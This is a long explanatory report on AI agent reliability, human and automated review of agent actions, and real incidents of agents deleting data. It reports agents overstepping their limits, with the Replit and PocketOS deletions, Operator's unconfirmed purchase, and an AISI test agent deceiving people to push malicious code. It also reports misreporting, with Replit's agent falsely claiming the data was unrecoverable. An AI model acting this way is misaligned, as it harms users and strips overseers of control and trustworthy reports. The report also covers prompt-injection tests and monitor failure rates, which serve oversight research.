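Liu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.25 between completing the right tasks and holding back on the wrong ones across all combinations of model and category, so each ability accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. For the two tasks within a pair, the correlation averaged −0.10 and was statistically significant in six of the 17 models. These results suggest that a buyer can infer almost nothing about an agent's restraint from its success at tasks.

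The negative link probably exists partly because an agent that is readier to act completes more tasks and stops less often. But restraint can improve with little loss of usefulness. Gemini 3 Flash completed 92% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 91%, yet Flash held back correctly 44% of the time and Pro 65%.

The software around a model also affects its performance. When the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.7 in a different agent program, the share of tasks on which it correctly held back rose from 79% to 92%, but the share it completed fell from 76% to 70%. A company therefore can't assume that a model's published score will apply to the product it buys.

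An agent also doesn't always make the same decision twice. When GPT-5.5 repeated the whole test three times, its results differed on 16% of the tasks where it should have held back. The shop's agent might question a suspicious claim one day and pay an identical one the next.

### Whether confidence can carry a threshold

The refund agent's 99% confidence can't yet be relied on. On the closest available test, most models' confidence had no visible connection with whether they succeeded. After special training, even the steps with the highest confidence led to success only about 60% of the time, although that was with a weak model. The tested models have successors, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 family, which may do better, but a seller would have to demonstrate that on refunds.

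The shop could run that test itself. It would use past claims, and the confidence ratings the agent gave before any payment, to choose a cutoff, then try the cutoff on new claims. If the agent made no mistakes on about 300 independent claims above the cutoff, the shop could be 95% confident that the error rate there was below 1%. If the agent made one mistake, the shop would need about 473 claims to be as confident. The shop should also compare the agent's ratings with a simple statistical formula based on the size of the claim and the customer's history, since the formula might well do better.

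An agent's confidence score is more useful when mistakes do little harm. A shop might need only a 60% chance of being right to put a temporary hold on a payment, and a score that has been checked against past cases could plausibly support that. The shop could also rank claims roughly by score to decide which ones a clerk reads first, since a bad score would waste some of the clerk's time but wouldn't pay out any money.

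## Agents in everyday use and the people who check them

Agents that often fail to stop on their own need a person or another program to stop them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often someone could do so. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents and had Claude classify them. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the calls looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

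Claude had to infer all this from the text around each call. In manual checks, it was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes labeled a call as having a human involved when there was none, so the true share with a person involved is probably below 73%. On the other hand, some customers may review work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Anthropic also can't tell whether the financial trades in its data really happened, and it believes many of the most alarming actions, such as stealing access keys, were security tests. Software engineering accounts for nearly half the calls, and each call is counted separately, so an agent that makes a thousand small edits adds a thousand calls to the total.

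Even if the 0.8% figure is accurate, irreversible calls can account for most of the risk. Suppose reversible and irreversible calls go wrong equally often, and a mistake costs $1 if it can be reversed and $500 if it can't. Irreversible calls would then cause about 80% of the expected losses.

### How oversight changes with experience

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where Claude stops.)

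Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the pattern could have other causes. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may simply have found the setting that turns it off. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The data cover only people who joined after mid-September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user and may have worked differently from the start.

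An interruption doesn't always mean that someone caught a mistake. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Among the customers' agents, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as tasks take more steps, so people are less involved in the tasks where agents are more likely to fail. Claude makes up for some of this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

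In later data, people still chose the goal and left most of the details to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each user message led to about 10 actions on average, about 5 for novices and 12 for experts.

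By June 2026, Anthropic found that about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking them first. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks.

### What people get from the extra actions

The best evidence on benefits comes from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

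AI may not have caused all of that increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months, they found a gain of 1.46 times. The rest of the increase happened for everyone at the same time, and the data aren't enough to tell how much of it came from AI.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. The researchers estimate that reversals per developer grew about 1.4 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times, so useful output seems to have grown faster than visible errors. Less visible errors are harder to rule out, because bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these repaired old defects or new ones written by AI. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

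More code also doesn't mean an equal increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, matching each AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

| Measure | Increase after adopting all three |
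|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

In four large app marketplaces, total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase, although most marketplaces had more new apps. Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review code, combine it and decide what to release. Some of the extra code may also have been worth little, and the researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

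If human steps are the bottleneck, companies have a strong reason to remove them. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode, in which a second model rather than the user reviews actions, complete about 25% more pull requests. But these customers chose to use the mode, so they may have been more productive anyway.

### Fewer people reading each change

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. People left written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and approved about half without comment, as before.

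The fall in coverage understates the increase in pull requests without human review, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests the company once handled, about 11 had none. In place of those 100, it later handled 310, and about 99 of them had no human review.

It is less clear how often people review agent-written code in public software projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, and its counts imply that a person reviewed only about 16%. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent-written pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate for human-written ones. The two papers used different samples, and a recorded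 review may involve little more than a click.

### Whether people notice an agent's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it independently. Researchers have worried about it since long before language models. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the old irony that people find it harder to intervene reliably as a system becomes more capable.

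Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in two. The researchers had told participants that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

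Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). When they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Advanced programmers fixed the defect in 57% of their tasks and beginners in 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

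Overall, people fixed about four in ten hidden defects both before and after seeing the agent visibly fail. Timing may matter, though. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

The agent's code was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, far more often than most people would tolerate at work. Rarer mistakes would probably be harder to catch, because people would have more reason to trust the agent. But a developer working on familiar code would have some advantages over these participants, including existing tests and a better idea of what the code should do.

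People have similar trouble supervising agents that operate a web browser. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a technology company to use an agent that shows its plan, actions and screenshots, and asks for approval before irreversible steps. 16 of 31 completed attempts at three set tasks were wrong. In one, the agent was supposed to add a pizza to an online order. The agent logged that it had added three items, and the participant believed this, but the cart showed only two.

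The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with another 12 people, the interface helped them find errors faster but did not make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old display. Participants often defended wrong answers by pointing to the agent's reasonable-looking process.

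### What happens at the approval prompt

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the rate was 97% in the company's figures from August 2026. These rates don't prove that users were inattentive, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in a thousand were dangerous. To find out whether users are checking, someone has to slip in requests that they should refuse.

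Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. They refused the command only 13.6% of the time, far below the roughly 40% catch rate at which review became worth its cost to the refund shop. They refused it about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

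Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands:

| Who stopped the command | Number of commands |
|---|---|
| Both | 137 |
| Automated reviewer only | 800 |
| Person only | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

So a company that already had the automated reviewer would have gained very little by adding one of these testers, who would have caught only six of the 116 commands the reviewer missed.

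The testers had less at stake than an engineer working on a live system, because none of the code was theirs. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study while making auto mode the default. But the automated reviewer did so much better than the testers that a careful engineer could catch several times as many commands as they did and still catch fewer than the reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, which makes sense only if they review more carefully than the testers did.

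### What automated reviewers miss

The automated reviewer does less well on the mistakes agents make in real work. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it could mistake a request to "clean up" a pull request for permission to overwrite the project's history.

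The reviewer also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, a million actions would include 100 dangerous ones. The reviewer would stop about 83 of those along with about 4,000 harmless actions, so nearly all its blocks would be false alarms. This is tolerable because the agent can usually find another way to continue, and Claude Code prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. But a user who gets that prompt has good reason to expect another false alarm.

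Evidence from real sessions also favours the automated reviewer, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

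In tests with deliberate attacks, the benefit of an automated reviewer depended on the agent. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to hide malicious instructions in material that agents would read. With no permission checks, 19% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's automated reviewer cut this to 5.8%. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. Because so few attacks succeeded without the reviewer, the test is much stronger evidence of those models' resistance to attack than of the reviewer's effectiveness.

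OpenAI describes its automated reviewer in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026). OpenAI reports that its coding agent Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with the reviewer, which approves around 99% of the actions it examines. As with human approvals, the 99% doesn't show how many dangerous actions get through. Most actions never reach the reviewer because they run in a sandbox, a sealed environment that limits what they can affect.

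Cursor, which makes another coding tool, found that its reviewer could reach different decisions on the same case, such as allowing it six times and blocking it four times. Its engineers take this as a sign that the rules are unclear and rewrite them until the decisions are more consistent.

### Approving each action or watching the work

Anthropic argues that people don't need to approve every action as long as they can step in when it matters, and that laws requiring such approval would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its experiment with paid testers supports the second claim. The evidence for the first is much weaker. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, but that doesn't show how many serious mistakes they catch or whether they catch them in time.

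Watching an agent also has problems. Six of the eight people interviewed for Zhou, Roy and colleagues' *When Should Users Check?* (2025) said they were still unsure when to check an agent, even though they could take over from it. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often skipped the reasoning an agent displayed because there was too much of it. In early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted over 45 minutes, and few people will watch closely for that long. Even someone who is watching can't interrupt a deletion that takes a second. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that asking a person after an irreversible action only notifies them of it.

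Zhou and colleagues tested a compromise in which the agent pauses for confirmation at a few points during a task. They chose the points with a model that compares the time spent checking with the time spent redoing work. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these pauses to checking only at the end, and the pauses cut average completion time by 13.5%.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps of 30 seconds each, with a 2% chance of a mistake at each step. A check takes 30 seconds and always finds the first mistake since the last check. The agent then correctly redoes everything from that mistake onwards.

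| When the person checks | Time checking | Average time redoing work | Total extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 15 minutes | 0.3 minutes | 15.3 minutes |
| After every ten steps | 1.5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| Only at the end | 0.5 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 4.4 minutes |

The best interval between checks is roughly √(2c/(qt)) steps, where c is the time a check takes, q is the chance of a mistake at each step and t is the time per step. Here it is ten steps. An agent that made a quarter as many mistakes would need checking half as often. The formula assumes that people find every mistake and that the agent can redo any step, so it doesn't apply to payments or deletions, which a person has to check before they happen.

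Asking for approval only before irreversible actions would also save people's attention for the decisions that need it most. If 0.8% of an agent's tool calls are irreversible, a job with 500 calls would produce about four approval requests instead of 500. The reviewer would be less tired by the last request, although Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The software would also have to recognise which actions are irreversible, which Waghmare and Sufi found hard even with time to study the tools. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) adds that systems should limit how often they ask, partly because an attacker could flood a reviewer with requests.

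People seem to engage more with plans than with individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect a change of mind or personal taste, but they show that people will say no when asked about what they want. However, reviewing a plan can't catch mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out, which is when it makes most of its decisions.

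Companies already combine these methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's browser agent Operator asks for confirmation before taking actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* also set limits before an agent starts, plan the work with it, and review the results.

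The content of an approval request may matter as much as its timing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests offering alternatives instead of a single recommendation, and asking what assumption an approval depends on. If an agent asks to delete a database that it has mislabelled as a test copy, its explanation will probably repeat the mistake. If the request also showed the time of the latest customer order in the database, the engineer would have a reason to refuse.

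## Case reports of costly automatic errors

The company with the mislabelled database is invented, but at least two real businesses have had an agent delete their live data. Accounts of such cases come mainly from the people who suffered the loss and the companies that sold the tools, and both have reasons to blame someone else. But when the two sides agree on the sequence of events, readers can usually tell which safeguard was missing.

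### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people program by describing what they want. The app's database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream. On the ninth day, Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code, and it then deleted the live database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports Lemkin's claim that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission.

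The freeze was an instruction and evidently left the agent with access to the data. Lemkin already knew that the agent might disregard it. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces a post in which he wrote that he had gone back to work that morning "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said an agent in development should never be able to delete data from the production database, which holds the live data. An agent confined to a test copy could have ignored the same instruction without affecting the live records.

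The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could reverse the deletion. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes, and *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit recovered the data. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first. If he had started collecting the contacts from scratch, the bad advice could have harmed him more than the deletion did.

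PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives the founder's account, written the next day:

1. An agent from Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the test environment when it found that a credential didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
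3. It looked for a way to do this and found an access token in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete data.
4. It sent one command, and Railway's interface for programs carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live data.

The deletion took nine seconds. The backups that Crane could see disappeared too, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

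Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway recovered all the data. It keeps disaster-recovery copies at another site, and the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Anyone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface, as Tom's Hardware also reports.

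This deletion falls into Waghmare and Sufi's class R3, hard to recover, because PocketOS depended on another company to restore the data. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could restore it. Even a complete recovery did not undo the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane says that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab says that Railway offers tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but admits that the broadest kind was the easiest to create. Both may be partly right, because the limits Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works, while Crane wanted a limit on what it can do, such as changing domains but not deleting data. A token limited to the test environment would probably have prevented this deletion,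 but one for the live environment might not have, even if Crane needed it only for domains.

Crane relies heavily on the agent's written "confession", in which it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about details from the chatbot itself. A language model composes such an explanation afterwards, and it may not match what led to the command. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a system that tracks versions of code. Deleting a storage volume breaks the spirit of that rule but not its wording. The evidence about the token is much stronger, because Crane and Railway publish the same command and agree that the token allowed it.

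In October 2026, press reports blamed an AI agent for a third deletion, probably wrongly. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) relays a claim by unnamed sources in the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server, where it deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before the premiere. The broadcaster, TV4, denied this. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation found human error and no AI involvement. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, but the launch has slipped to 2027.

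### A dozen eggs and a trading loss

In February 2025, the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He logged in to his grocery delivery accounts so that it could search them, which also gave it access to his saved credit cards. Then he walked away. In less than ten minutes, Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, Fowler writes in *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025). The eggs cost $13.19, and the rest went on delivery, other fees and a tip. Operator had already found a dozen for $5.99 at another shop, though that shop had a $20 minimum order.

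According to OpenAI's launch announcement, quoted by Futurism, Operator should have asked before making the purchase. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that it was examining why Operator "occasionally" didn't send confirmations, which suggests his was not the only case. OpenAI planned to improve detection of situations in which the model should ask, which suggests that the safeguard depended partly on the model's judgment. Operator could not have made the purchase if the account had no saved card, whatever the model decided.

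Fowler also had Operator search his internet provider's website for a cheaper plan, and it reported one at $13 a month. He was paying $68, so he checked the page and saw that the plan cost $13 less than his current one. Operator had missed a minus sign. When he asked for the full price, it gave the correct total and reported that the plan would go up by $16 after an introductory period. Fowler lost only the moment he spent checking, because he read the wrong prediction before anyone acted on it. If Operator had signed him up as freely as it bought the eggs, he would have had a contract to get out of.

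Knight Capital's 2012 loss involved conventional trading software, not AI, but it is useful here because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated it in far more detail than anyone has investigated the agent cases. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes a router that split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last.

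That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. The old function was built to stop sending orders once the customer had all the shares requested. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that triggered this stop and did not retest the function. On 1 August, the eighth server therefore kept buying and selling without limit. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information.

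Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of positions it didn't want and lost more than $460 million. The trades also moved prices, so some other investors got worse deals than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss:

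- Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.
- The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At the average pace, the positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop would have acted almost at once.
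- Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.
- Engineers trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This switched on the old function there too and made things worse.

People were therefore watching throughout and could intervene, but they didn't understand the fault in time to help. The SEC concluded that, without suitable controls, the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's case, without admitting or denying the findings.

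Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Amazon's disputed outage

In December 2025, an interruption affected Cost Explorer, a service that customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, use to track their spending. A spokesperson confirmed the interruption to Reuters, but Amazon published a rebuttal of the Financial Times's account of the cause. The article, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, relied on Amazon employees and other people familiar with the matter. The Decoder summarises their claims.

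| Question | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What caused it? | Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A role with the wrong access settings, which is user error |
| How serious was it? | A 13-hour interruption | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer enquiries |
| Why did nobody stop it? | AI tools had an operator's permissions, and no second person had to approve the change | The engineer had broader permissions than expected |
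| Was there a second incident? | Yes, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer | It is false that a second event affected AWS |

According to The Decoder, Amazon had earlier told the Financial Times that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if something went wrong in an internal system, but Amazon hasn't explained what it was.

The two accounts of the December event conflict less than they seem to. Amazon blames access control rather than AI autonomy, but both could have contributed. The permissions made the deletion possible, and if the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro then selected that action. As Amazon says, an engineer with the same permissions could have caused the same outage by hand, but an engineer might not have, since deleting a whole environment is an extreme way to make a change. Amazon says it has seen no evidence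 that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but its public replies give no figures. It now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which should help whether a person or an AI tool is making the change.

The effects were also small by Amazon's standards. In October 2025, a 15-hour AWS outage took many companies' services offline, including ChatGPT. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon blamed the October outage on a bug in its automation software. As at Knight, ordinary software with enough authority did far more damage than any AI agent in these cases.

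### An agent that wrote to strangers

The best-documented case of an agent sending harmful messages comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI was measuring how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It gave them open internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to find the limits of their abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs in July 2026, agents took unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations.

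In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to approve the code, and it sent deceptive messages to others. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

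The activity began on 25 July, but nobody was monitoring the test as it ran. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving its systems, and staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there and to notify the users who had already received its messages.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so the agent did not break out of anything. AISI hadn't told the agents to stay away from real people, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. Limiting access to approved download sites would have let the agents get their tools without reaching strangers.

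### Wrong beliefs, broken instructions and excess authority

These cases involve different combinations of three faults. An agent can be wrong about the facts, break an instruction, or have authority its task doesn't need. Reports often describe all of these cases as an AI "going rogue", which doesn't distinguish between the faults.

| Case | False belief | Instruction or rule | Authority beyond what the task needed |
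|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | That nobody could restore the data (after the deletion) | Broke a code freeze | Could delete live data |
| PocketOS | That the deletion would affect only the test environment, by the agent's own account | Broke a rule against guessing, by the agent's own account | Could delete any data in the account |
| Operator | The total price (after the purchase) | Did not ask for the required confirmation | Could use saved credit cards |
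| Amazon | Not reported | None reported | Had an operator's permissions |
| AISI's test | In some runs, that the task had no permitted solution | Had no specific instruction against it | Could contact anyone on the internet |

Only the PocketOS deletion is clearly a case of a wrong prediction leading to a wrong action. If the agent had been right about the test environment, the same command would have deleted some test data and done little harm. In the Replit and Operator cases, the agents' known factual errors came after the damage, so correcting them would not have prevented it. Neither company has explained how its agent assessed the situation when it acted. More accurate models would therefore help prevent some of these failures, but possibly not most of them.

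AISI's case is harder to classify. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agents to think that they could only solve the challenge by going beyond it. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so that false belief can't fully explain the misbehavior. AISI also can't be certain to what extent the agents thought the scenario was fictional.

An AI system can also act on false information from its operators. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A more capable model might have detected the mistake, but the people who set up the test were in a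 better position to check.

Instructions failed at Replit because nothing enforced them, as in the experiments with simulated tools. An instruction can make a harmful action less likely but can't prevent it. Narrower authority would have limited the damage in all five cases, regardless of the agent's predictions or instructions.

### What the cases leave out

The systems in these cases all had broad authority, partly because failures that do no harm don't become news. If an agent tries to delete a database with a read-only password, it gets an error message and the incident goes unreported. The cases are good evidence that excess authority allowed these particular losses, but not of how often agents with broad authority cause losses.

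To estimate how often AI agents delete live databases, someone would have to count the runs in which nothing went wrong. The published cases are consistent with very different rates. Suppose two deletions become public in a year. If agents worked on live databases 10 million times that year and every deletion made the news, the rate would be one in five million. If they did so 100,000 times and only one deletion in 50 made the news, it would be one in 1,000. A company that gains $50 from each job and would lose $200,000 from a deletion breaks even at one deletion in 4,000 jobs, so on average it would profit from using the agent at the first rate and lose money at the second.

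Fowler's $31 purchase became famous because he writes a newspaper column, but many failures probably never reach a newspaper. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, Railway customer johanstivenrengifo reports that he or she asked the company's built-in agent to analyse a connection error, and that it deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty one. Nobody has verified this account, and it seems to conflict with Abdelwahab's statement that the built-in agent holds destructive operations for the user to review. The thread has no replies, and the customer later marked it as solved without saying how.

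Successes are even less likely to become public. In his post about the deletion, Lemkin also wrote that the agent had helped rewrite the app's core pages that day and made them "much better". In the week of the egg purchase, Operator booked a restaurant and changed a privacy setting for Fowler, though it also got a calendar date wrong and failed at web research. Without such details, readers see the harm from letting an agent act but not the benefits.

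The number of reports doesn't show how many errors occurred, because one event can be reported many times. GeekWire notes that numerous outlets repeated the Financial Times's story about Amazon, while the AI Incident Database has one report of the egg purchase. Automatic records can also preserve early mistakes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to write summaries of incidents. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (OECD, 2025) refers to permanent data loss, although Replit recovered the data. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (OECD, 2026) lists significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered everything, and the 30 hours seem to come from Crane's description of how long he had been waiting for an answer. Adding up the losses in these entries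 would therefore overstate the total.

The cases also don't allow a comparison with people, because there is no count of how often employees delete the wrong thing. If TV4 is right, the Swedish production company lost a season of television with no agent involved. An agent that destroys one database in 10,000 jobs would be an improvement on a worker who destroys two in 10,000, unless the agent works so much faster that it destroys more databases in total.

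Of these cases, only AISI's includes a count of runs without unauthorised actions. Unauthorised actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates don't measure how often the models would misbehave independently, because later agents found and used public messages and accounts that an earlier one had left. The models also ran with safety filters off and sometimes with a faulty prompt, so AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

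## Practices and rules that tie permission to proven reliability

A measured failure rate is useful only if it changes what an agent may do. The online shop could give its refund agent more freedom as it builds a reliable record, limit what any mistake can cost, or require outside proof of the facts before each payment. Regulators of factories, medical software and stock trading combined such methods long before companies gave language models tools.

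### Permission in stages

Under staged permission, a system starts with no influence and gains some each time it passes a test. In the first stage, which engineers call shadow mode, it runs alongside people and records decisions that nobody sees. It then makes recommendations, later prepares actions for a person to approve, and finally acts alone. If it starts to fail, the operator moves it back to an earlier stage. Google's cooling system went through some of these stages, moving from recommendations to direct control.

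Silent running gives the cleanest evidence of accuracy because people decide without seeing the system's answer. Once clerks can see what the refund agent recommends, they may defer to it, so the rate of agreement is weak evidence of its accuracy. The shop can avoid this by having a second clerk judge a random sample of claims without seeing the agent's decision.

But silent running can't show how people will respond to the agent. Fraudsters have no reason to probe a system that pays nobody, so its error rate may rise once it starts paying.

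### How many clean trials a claim needs

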